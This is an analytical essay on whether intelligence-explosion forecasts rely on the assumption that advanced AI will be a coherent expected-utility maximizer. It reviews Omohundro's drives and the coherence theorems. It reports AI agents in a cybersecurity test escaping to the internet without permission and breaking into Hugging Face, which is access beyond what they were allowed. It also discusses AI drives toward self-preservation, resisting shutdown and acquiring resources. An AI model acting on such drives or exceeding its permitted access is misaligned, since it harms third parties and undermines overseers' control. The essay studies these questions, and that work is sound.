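# Intelligence explosion forecasts without the coherent-agent assumption

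## The two beliefs in question

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI, so that progress accelerates. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and economists and AI researchers have begun to use growth equations to forecast an intelligence explosion.

The second belief, which developed alongside the first, is that a sufficiently capable AI system will act as an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale of preferences. This belief is about how a machine chooses, while the first is about how fast a technology develops. For years writers on AI risk presented the two as parts of a single view, though it is not obvious why anyone would hold them together.

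### What an intelligence explosion is

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The acceleration comes from a loop in which AI systems do research on AI, the research yields better AI systems, and those systems do more and better research.

"Faster and faster" here means growth that eventually outpaces every exponential. If AI capability doubled every six months forever, its growth would be exponential, which is dramatic but steady. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows this with the simplest growth equation, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to the present level. To outpace every exponential, the rate has to rise more than in proportion to the level. Everyday usage is looser. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026),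 in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a definition that mentions both exponential growth and AI that builds its successor faster each time in the same sentence.

Progress in AI comes partly from more and better chips and partly from better software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. Chip production takes years to expand, while a better algorithm can be used almost at once. Much recent attention has therefore gone to a software intelligence explosion, in which software alone drives the acceleration while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes as its starting point AI that can substitute for any remote research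 worker at a leading AI company. The paper abbreviates the name of such a system as ASARA; a plainer name is an automated researcher.

Whether the loop then speeds up or dies away depends largely on the returns to software research (r), the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness for each doubling of the cumulative research done on it. If r is above 1, better software adds research labour faster than new ideas become harder to find, so each doubling comes sooner than the last, whereas progress fades if r is below 1. A fixed supply of chips for experiments may also limit how much extra research labour can achieve, which is called a compute bottleneck.

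Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. In recent forecasts, a fast takeoff takes months or a few years. Chan and colleagues work through a case that assumes full automation of AI research, favourable returns and no other bottleneck. In this case, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress runs at ten times today's pace.

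Older writing used "fast" for much shorter takeoffs. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, reports that Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Most of the takeoffs that forecasters now call fast would be moderate by his definition. The speed of a takeoff is also separate from how concentrated it is. In a local takeoff, one project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, but a whole industry could in principle accelerate together.

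### What a coherent agent is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker values staying dry without an umbrella to carry at 10, staying dry with one at 5, and getting wet at 0. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected-utility maximizer takes the umbrella.

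The numbers measure how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another, because the order of preference alone is not enough to settle the choice. If the numbers were 8, 4 and 2, the ranking would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home. The preferences need not be selfish. The theory describes how people ought to choose, and it predicts their actual choices rather badly.

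A coherent agent is a system whose choices fit together as if it were maximizing expected utility, whether or not it actually calculates expected utilities. The classic illustration of what can go wrong for an agent without coherent preferences is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example set in 1955, in which a dean offers contracts to a new professor. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, because the title is better and the difference in pay is small. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the difference in pay is now large. She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps, first to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then back to the full professorship.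 She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

She can escape this pump if she knows all three offers in advance, by reasoning backwards, stopping after the first swap and keeping the assistant post. Gustafsson accepts this and builds one that works even on someone who reasons backwards. In her case, the dean would first offer to let her keep the full professorship for a fee and close the matter. If she refused, he would offer the associate post, and if she refused that too, the assistant post. She can tell that at the last step she would take the assistant post over the full professorship, so at the step before she would take the associate post. Her choice now is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship less a fee. She prefers the full professorship less a fee, so she pays to keep a post she already had.

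Expected utility requires more than preferences without cycles. Preferences must also meet conditions called completeness, independence and continuity, and for continuity Gustafsson finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. The professor might also deny that her choices are inconsistent by insisting that a contract regained after three bribes is a different outcome from the same contract kept for free. If she may divide outcomes as finely as she likes, any string of choices is consistent. Gustafsson blocks this move with a rule about which outcomes count as the same. Without some such rule, calling a machine coherent tells us very little about it. The coherent-agent assumption is therefore stronger than coherence alone, since it holds that sufficiently advanced AI will be a coherent agent with lasting goals of its own.

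### Task pursuit, long-run autonomy and coherence

Words like "agentic" and "goal-directed" cover at least three properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. It may pursue a task when someone gives it one. It may act on its own over long periods, deciding what to do next without a prompt. And it may be coherent across all its choices, so that what it does about money fits what it does about safety.

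*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov, as steering the board towards positions it labelled as winning while Kasparov tried to steer it elsewhere. Deep Blue was very good at task pursuit but had no long-run autonomy, since it did nothing between games. Its moves fitted a single goal closely, but coherence is easy to achieve when every choice is about chess.

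A company is nearly the reverse. It hires, borrows, sues and outlives its founders without waiting for instructions from outside, but it can also sell a product that its engineers have already cancelled. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tested intuitions about how intelligence relates to coherence in a pilot survey of scientists he knew. Some volunteers listed 60 animals, people, organizations and machine-learning models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, which he explained partly as how well one fixed utility function would account for the entity's behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. The sample was tiny and the coherence rankings differed greatly between raters, so this is weak evidence for a general law, but the point about companies hardly depends on one. A comment under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates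 its case*, a LessWrong forum post, gives the example of Google, which is more capable than when it had ten employees and, in the commenter's view, less coherent.

In its simplest form, a chatbot takes up whatever task a user sets, drops it when the conversation ends, and will help the next user with the opposite. But the same models now run as agents, and Chan and colleagues report that the best of them complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took seconds in 2023. Agents that work on their own for longer can cause trouble without any grand plan. In an incident the same paper describes, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test found a way to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents pursued their task beyond its limits, but the incident does not establish that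 they had a goal that would have outlasted the test.

Models also don't seem to become more consistent when they work for longer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits AI models' errors into a systematic part, where a model goes wrong the same way each time, and a random part, where its answers vary. The random share grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer, and greater scale did not reliably shrink it. The models date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's. Random errors also differ from cyclic preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about coherence, but it is still a reason not to infer coherence from a model's ability to work for a long time.

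An automated researcher, by definition, has to pursue tasks. It also needs a fair amount of autonomy, since some research projects run for months, but nothing in the definition requires it to be coherent.

### How two beliefs can be tied

The growth models of the last few years project a fast takeoff from quantities such as software quality, research labour and computing power, without using a utility function. Yet when Yudkowsky summed up the debate in 2013, he listed the intelligence explosion as one of four major theses. The others were that a mind can have almost any preferences, that human values do not reduce to a simple formula, and that most goals give a rational agent reason to gather resources and protect its goals. If one can forecast the explosion without such agents, it is unclear why it was grouped with these theses. The answer may depend on what kind of connection between them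 is meant.

One belief might follow from the other. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-improvement pushes a system towards maximizing expected utility. One can also argue in the opposite direction that an agent with almost any goal could achieve more of it by becoming smarter, and so has a motive to start an explosion. Derivation is the closest connection between the two beliefs, but also the easiest to refute, because a single clear route to an explosion without coherent agents would show that one doesn't require the other. The motive also doesn't determine the speed of improvement. Yudkowsky himself proposed setting aside what an AI wants and asking how fast it could improve if it were trying to, because an agent that badly wants to be smarter may still get poor returns on its effort.

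The two beliefs might instead be premises of one conclusion. For example, the case for evacuating a valley may rest on both the weather forecast and the state of the dam, though neither is evidence for the other. Yudkowsky's four theses similarly combine to imply that it matters greatly whether designers can give the first AI to undergo an intelligence explosion the right preferences and keep them stable. If the coherent-agent assumption failed, that conclusion would need new support, but the growth forecast would be unaffected.

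A shared definition also links the two beliefs, but it is harder to notice. Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering. An intelligence explosion is then an explosion in the power to satisfy preferences, so the definition already assumes an agent. He warns that it may not suit the study of growth, and the recent models mostly measure something else. Ord remarks that a model which tracks only how cheaply AI can do research describes a "labour explosion" and not, strictly, an intelligence explosion.

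Finally, the same people may hold both beliefs because they learned them from the same books and colleagues. Only history or surveys can establish such a link. Community does seem to influence these views. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and nearly all were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews can't be treated as an opinion poll. The definition given to participants described AI that builds better AI and did not mention the AI's goals.

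## Does self-improvement turn an AI into an expected-utility maximizer?

The argument that self-improvement makes AI systems coherent comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on an AI that could improve itself. He presented it at the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco and again at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. He argued that any AI that can examine and change itself will come to behave like the rational agent in an economics textbook, whatever its original design, be it a neural network, a theorem prover or an evolutionary algorithm.

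### Omohundro's argument

The argument starts from the definition of an intelligent system in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of the Memphis lecture, as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Everything such a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and having more of these resources makes success more likely for almost any goal. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), from the San Francisco lecture, defines a vulnerability as something that uses up resources with no benefit from the system's own point of view.

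His example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. They drive from Palo Alto to San Francisco, on to Berkeley and back to Palo Alto, where they have the same reason to set off again. Unlike the professor with cyclic preferences, who lost her money to a scheming dean, the driver wastes time and fuel even though nobody is exploiting them.

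Omohundro then argues that a self-improving system will remove such flaws more thoroughly than evolution does. When Omohundro was young, a male bird mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew into it for hours, and it came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring and the habit would have died out. But evolution selects only for behaviour in situations that actually occur, and competitors in a market similarly exploit only the weaknesses they have found. A system that can study its own design can consider every situation in which it might waste resources and change itself before any loss occurs.

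The last step is a theorem from the 1940s, in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Omohundro conceded that an AI with a complicated history might not obey the axioms, so he tried to derive the same result from the assumption that the AI has no vulnerabilities. His proof is in an appendix to *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), which *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith 2008) summarizes. The proof rules out cyclic preferences because a system that has them wastes resources going round in circles, and it rules out valuing a gamble inconsistently with its prizes because a bookie can exploit that. Suppose a system values one object at $100 and another at nothing, but would pay $60 for a coin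 flip between them. The bookie sells it the coin flip for $60, then buys back whichever object it wins at the system's own price, which is $100 or $0 and so averages $50. The system loses an average of $10 a round, for as many rounds as the bookie likes.

Smith admires this proof because it needs hardly any axioms, but notes that it seems to rely on something like money. A homeowner who buys fire insurance also loses money on average, and nobody considers this a flaw that needs fixing. The usual explanation is that losing a house hurts more than paying the premiums, so equal sums of money do not always have equal utility. The bookie's argument therefore works only in a currency whose units always have equal utility, and the existence of such a currency is a large part of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

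Omohundro derives four drives from rational behaviour. A system will use its resources more efficiently, for instance by shifting memory between parts of its program until an extra unit would be equally useful in each. It will preserve itself, since a chess program can't win games once it is switched off, and it will protect its utility function for the same reason. It will acquire more resources, which may lead even a chess machine to try to build a spaceship. It will also look for new ways to increase its utility. Omohundro calls this drive creativity and hopes it will produce music and poetry. An explicit goal can override these default drives, though doing so has drawbacks.

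The drives depend on much weaker assumptions than the theorem does. Any system with a goal and some foresight has a reason to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from reaching the goal, even if its other preferences are inconsistent. So even if the theorem fails, an AI may well have these drives, and it could be dangerous without being an expected-utility maximizer.

### Would a system remove all its vulnerabilities?

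Omohundro himself says in the Memphis lecture that the system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive". The abstract of his 2008 paper, which Self-Aware Systems (2007) posted in advance, likewise describes AI systems as striving only to approximate rational economic behaviour. No real machine can calculate the expected utility of everything it might do, so some irrationality will always remain. How much remains is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

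In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider it nearly certain that an AI could develop Omohundro's drives and become a utility maximizer without anyone having intended it, because each change would help the AI with its original goal. They think the stronger claim, that almost any AI very probably would, rests on several hidden assumptions. Humans have goals too, yet some people avoid becoming more rational. People are also exploitable in theory but don't lose much in practice. They buy overpriced extended warranties, but they rarely fall for the same blatant swindle repeatedly.

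Their best point is that an expected-utility maximizer finds any avoidable loss intolerable, however small, but a system that is not yet a maximizer has no reason to share this attitude. It may be content to lose a little now and then. So only a system that has already removed all its flaws has the full incentive to remove them. Before that, a system has to weigh the losses it would avoid against the risk that a rewrite will permanently discard something it values. Armstrong and his co-authors think a system that understands itself poorly might reasonably decline to rewrite itself.

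The driver in Omohundro's example prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley, San Francisco to Palo Alto, and Berkeley to San Francisco, so he keeps driving in a circle. He can break the cycle by giving up any one of these preferences. He ends up in Berkeley if he gives up the first, Palo Alto if he gives up the second, and San Francisco if he gives up the third. Each change stops the wasted driving, but his old preferences don't tell him which to choose. He could also keep all three preferences and resolve not to make the trip twice.

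Some critics doubt that the process would begin. Omohundro expects that a system whose goals are implicit in a complicated program will work out what they are and write them down, because a later modification might otherwise lose them. The forum post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* asks why a program that just happens to make intelligent decisions, with no explicit architecture for goals, would do this. Omohundro can reply that he defined AI as something that pursues goals. That is a fair answer, but it limits his argument to designs that have goals.

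Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) denies that a chess program could resist shutdown. The program's goal has meaning only within the chess positions its designers gave it to search, and those don't include being unplugged. This seems right about Deep Blue, but it is much less reassuring about a system that operates a computer, whose possible actions already include copying files, running programs and contacting other machines. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test used ordinary actions like these to get out of the test.

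### Hanson and the economic agent

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked in December 2008 whether AIs are *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic models. His essay, a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), responds to Yudkowsky and does not mention Omohundro, but it bears directly on how much Omohundro's conclusion would matter if it were true.

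Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson filled his forecasts with little black boxes that resembled humans. Hanson found this odd, because people usually complain that economists' agents are not human enough. By default, economists assume that people live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes, much as physicists assume frictionless surfaces. Agents this simple, he wrote, could be people or AIs, and an economist would seldom know which. He added that the models would fit AIs better if agents could copy themselves, save backups, run at different speeds, trade parts of their minds, and open those minds to inspection to prove that they were honest.

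If Hanson is right, a proof that AIs will become rational economic agents would reveal very little about what sets them apart, because economists already model workers and firms that way. Economists also think they understand how thoroughly selfish agents can cooperate, with somewhat more spending on policing. Omohundro reached a much darker conclusion from the same theory, that a rational chess machine would behave like a sociopath obsessed with chess. The two accounts differ mostly in what surrounds the agent, since Hanson's agents face rivals and enforced contracts, whereas Omohundro's machine treats every barrier as a problem to solve.

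Yudkowsky replied that AIs are more like economic agents than humans are. He thought Hanson had left out that an AI can expand its own brain and redesign its own software, and that this brings far sharper gains than adding workers. Hanson answered that his models already included better mind parts as a kind of product innovation, and that their debate was about how easy such parts are to improve. Both men were willing to treat AIs as economic agents but still disagreed about the intelligence explosion.

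### What the theorems cover

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that being an expected-utility maximizer can be a trivial property. Take any system at all and write down what it does after every possible history of the world. Now define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the system takes the action it would in fact take, and 0 for any other action:

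U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system maximizes this function. A robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximizer by this standard, and no bookie can exploit it, because it has no use for anything a bookie could take. We therefore cannot predict that an advanced AI will gather resources or resist shutdown if we know only that it will maximize *some* utility function. The construction uses the same loophole as the professor's claim that a contract regained after three bribes is a new outcome.

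As Shah observes, this objection does not fully apply to Omohundro's argument. Omohundro assumes at the outset that the AI has goals in the world, and a system with such goals can waste resources by its own standards. A defender of the coherence arguments can therefore say that they apply, and have real content, once a system is goal-directed. Nobody wants to build a superintelligent twitching robot, as Shah agrees. But under this defence, the goals come from what people choose to build, and self-improvement only makes those goals more consistent.

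An agent can be goal-directed and fully coherent without ruthlessly collecting resources. The forum post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* notes that a utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as on the state of the world. For example, a trading program could value profit but give great weight to never deceiving a client. Its preferences would still be complete and free of cycles, so checking them for exploitable flaws would give it no reason to give up its aversion to deception.

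The more damaging objection is that the theorem doesn't exist. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed the results cited for the claim that any agent who isn't an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns agents who satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) and contains nothing about exploitation. Leonard Savage's theorem is similar, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. The "Dutch book" arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does involve inferior strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

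Thornley thinks Omohundro's proof goes wrong by ignoring completeness and continuity. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. They instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which no expected-utility maximizer has.

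Gaps in an agent's preferences permit a money pump but don't force the agent into one. An agent with an egg and a dollar could trade both for an album, since it doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. It could then trade the album for the egg alone, leaving it a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up the egg and the dollar would therefore refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them, this policy never requires it to act against a preference.

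An agent with this policy is a real alternative to an expected-utility maximizer. It will refuse to swap the album for an egg if it once gave up an egg and a dollar, but it might make the same swap if it has owned the album all along. No fixed values for eggs, albums and dollars can explain both choices. Including the agent's whole history in the outcomes could explain them, but then the twitching robot would also count as an expected-utility maximizer.

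Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for completeness, but Thornley thinks the same policy defeats it. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they can't establish it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley would have to argue more compellingly against completeness and against other possible ways of building a Dutch book. That seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because Omohundro claimed that every system without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim.

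Omohundro's argument supports only the more modest claim that a goal-directed system able to inspect itself will probably remove preference cycles and other obvious waste when doing so is easy. The system may keep gaps in its preferences indefinitely, and a system with such gaps is not a coherent agent in the sense the theorem was meant to establish.

### When a laboratory trains the successor

Omohundro had in mind a system that understands its own behaviour and edits itself. In the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems do research at a company, and the company trains new models on the results. The model that does the research is usually not the one that improves. This matters to the argument because it changes who looks for the vulnerabilities and who bears the losses they cause.

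At an AI laboratory, engineers look for a model's flaws, with increasing help from AI systems that follow their instructions. They test models before release, collect complaints and hire people to attack the models. This puts them somewhere between evolution and Omohundro's self-editing machine. Like the self-editing machine, they can imagine a failure before it does any harm. But they have a deadline and a budget, and they mostly fix what shows up in tests and in use. A strange preference that affects no task and no customer can survive from one model to the next, just as birds' hostility to their own reflections could survive before there were car bumpers for them to attack.

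The resources also belong to someone else. Omohundro defines a vulnerability as a waste by the system's own standards, but a laboratory removes what is wasteful by the laboratory's standards. The two often overlap. An agent that spends a night changing a file back and forth between two versions wastes the company's computing power, and a shopping agent that a clever seller can lead through a circle of losing trades wastes its users' money. A company has good reason to train both habits away. Armstrong and his colleagues expected the pressure towards rationality to be strongest where competitors exploit weaknesses, as they do in commercial use. Even there, a spending limit may be a cheaper remedy than a complete set of preferences.

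Commercial pressure favours coherence within a task much more than coherence across all the tasks that a model performs. A chatbot might help one user write a speech supporting a new airport and the next user write a speech opposing it. If the chatbot had a lasting view about the airport, it would be working against itself, but the company would still have served two customers. A company might even pay to keep some gaps in a model's preferences, for instance if it wanted the model to have no preference about whether its operators shut it down.

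An AI also has a weaker motive to improve a successor than to improve itself. In Omohundro's account, a system improves its algorithms because it will then serve its present goals better forever. An automated researcher that designs another model's training has this reason only if it has a goal that the other model will serve. If it does, much of the argument still applies. The researcher could treat the successor as a future self, try to pass its goals on, and look for flaws that might endanger them many generations later. Thousands of copies of one model working on the next could do this quite thoroughly. But the argument then requires an AI that starts with lasting goals of its own, which is half of the coherent-agent assumption.

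### From explosion to coherence

Even in its strongest form, Omohundro's argument makes coherence a result of self-improvement and doesn't require the AI to be coherent at the start. An AI that was already coherent would have no incoherence to correct. Yudkowsky described a similar process in December 2008. In what he called the default case, an AI first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Later it becomes smart enough to guarantee that a change will preserve its values, and from then on they are frozen. On this account, the early part of the explosion happens without a stable agent.

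A model that derives an explosion from software quality, research labour and chips, with no coherent agent in its equations, is therefore compatible with everything Omohundro claimed, just as a population forecast with no term for traffic is compatible with large cities having traffic jams. Such a model even gives his argument some support, because it makes the improvement he starts from more likely, although this is mostly improvement through a laboratory training successors. An AI lineage would count against him if it had improved through many generations, could inspect and repair itself, and still had cycles and gaps in its preferences. Growth equations cannot provide such a case, because they describe how fast research advances and contain no choices to check for consistency.

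## What the original explosion argument took from the theory of agents

I. J. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, more than forty years before Omohundro's lectures. Good was a Bayesian statistician who had published an article called "Rational decisions" in 1952, so he knew the theory of rational agents. If his argument had depended on that theory, we would expect to find it in his 1965 paper.

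### From what a machine can do to what it will do

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine. Good concluded from these two claims, both about ability, that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

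Expected utility appears only later, in a discussion of how a listener recognizes words in a noisy signal, which has no bearing on whether machines will design better machines. Good thought it was rational to estimate the probability of each interpretation and then choose among them with their utilities in mind. He mentioned that rationality had been defined as maximizing expected utility, but immediately added that one must also account for the effort of thinking. Because of that effort, it is worth replacing a garbled sound with the nearest familiar word.

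Good also weighed costs against uncertain benefits when he asked whether the machine was worth building, though the agent making that choice is a human funder. Someone had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more. Good priced an ultraintelligent machine at perhaps a million times that, a "megakeynes", but admitted that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

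Good discusses the machine's own wishes twice. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replied that it could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This might satisfy a machine that fears replacement, but a machine with no interest in improvement would need somebody to tell it to improve. Good also wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and Yudkowsky quote this passage near the start of their papers, but both end the quotation just before that condition. The condition concerns whether people can control the machine, so the machine's disposition affects what follows the explosion, not whether it happens.

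Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that could design a better one might not do so. The philosopher David Chalmers made this gap explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He used AI+ to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI+ will lead to AI++ unless there are "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

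Chalmers's main premise is his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But he accepted that returns might diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Which case holds depends on how hard it is to design minds, not on what the designers want.

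Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence". Let G(x) measure some ability of a system x, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest level of that ability that x can build into another system. Suppose people can build a system δ times as good at programming as they are, where δ is greater than 1, and that G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on. The new system can then build one at least δ times as good as itself, and each successor can do the same. After n generations, programming ability is at least δⁿ times the human level, provided each system builds the best successor it can. Other abilities explode too if they rise with G.

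Motives enter the argument through the proviso. Chalmers divided defeaters into situational ones, such as wars and energy shortages, and motivational ones, which he thought most likely. People might decide against building AI+. An AI+ might decline to build a successor, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it saw that a successor would not serve its interests. One could reply that a single AI+ would be enough if it greatly valued creating better systems. Chalmers thought this might be right if that system came first, but that otherwise other AI+ systems might keep it under control.

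So his argument requires that somebody who can build the next system chooses to and that nobody stops them, but not that an AI wants anything in particular. The only place he assumed that AI systems have goals was his discussion of how people might make the outcome good, and he warned that even this might be a sort of anthropomorphism. He did say that an explosion among systems without goals of their own would be limited, because he thought such systems would themselves be limited. But if G is programming ability, a system that programs superbly whenever asked would seem to be enough.

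In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. If we could teach someone to be a better teacher than anyone alive, that superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Teachers have goals, and many would be delighted if their pupils surpassed them, but motivation does not produce an explosion without the right returns. The parody fails, if it does, because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains have limited capacity.

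### Whose effort drives the growth

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reduced the question of speed to a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance has no units and is more a way of sorting considerations than a forecast. But "optimization power" sounds like something an agent has, and Bostrom also argued that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to make itself smarter. Readers can therefore easily take the ratio to describe an agent improving itself.

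Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turned the ratio into an equation that shows how much depends on this reading. If I is the system's intelligence, t is time and recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k.

Here αI is the effort the system itself contributes, which grows with its intelligence, and β is the effort from outside, for instance from a team of researchers. If α is zero, the researchers do everything and intelligence rises in a straight line. If α is positive, intelligence grows exponentially, which Benthall calls an intelligence explosion. A stricter definition requires growth to outpace every exponential, which could happen, for example, if recalcitrance fell as intelligence rose. If it fell in inverse proportion and outside effort were negligible, the rate of growth would be proportional to I², and the equation's solution would reach infinity in a finite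 time. If recalcitrance instead rose steadily with intelligence, growth would settle into a straight line even though the system was still working on itself.

Benthall's equation doesn't support his claim that the system's motivation to increase its own intelligence is necessary, though not sufficient, for an explosion. The term αI requires the system's contribution to grow as it becomes more intelligent. A company can arrange that by putting each new model to work on the next one, even if the model has no motive to make the next one better. A comment on the LessWrong page of *Superintelligence 6* points out that even in Bostrom's account, much of the early increase in effort comes from people who become interested in the project and enlarge it. An explosion requires feedback from the system's abilities to the effort spent on improving it, and a motive inside the system is only one way to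 get this.

Treating the explosion as something an agent does to itself also makes the argument easier to attack. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique, targets the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement. Benthall's own objection concerns an agent that predicts the world with Bayes' theorem and tries to improve its predictions by changing itself. It can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs without evidence, and it can't get better data without interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that an explosion through changes to algorithms alone is very unlikely.

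However, today's algorithms may be far from their limit. AI companies also continually buy chips and collect data, so an objection to a solitary agent applies less strongly to a company or an industry. The hardware limit still matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed.

### Yudkowsky's multiplication factor

Yudkowsky tried most deliberately among these writers to separate the speed of an explosion from the goals of the AI. His central quantity is the return on "cognitive reinvestment", or using the products of thought to get more or better thinking. He introduced it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in 1942.

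Fermi's team had stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a pile. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom emits more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1, and the reaction dies away if k is below 1 unless a source keeps supplying neutrons. Adding bricks raises k because a neutron has more chances to hit an atom before it leaves the pile, and inserting rods coated with cadmium lowers k because cadmium absorbs neutrons. As the team drew a rod out in steps, the neutron level rose and levelled off each time, until a last pull of twelve inches brought k to 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

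The doubling took as long as two minutes because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, the equivalent of a delayed neutron is an improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for factories, by rewriting its software or acquiring more existing computers. A software intelligence explosion would have to be prompt in this sense. A constant k above 1 gives only exponential growth, though, so k = 1 isn't the same threshold as r = 1 in recent models.

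Yudkowsky said he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He used k to set out three positions on AI.

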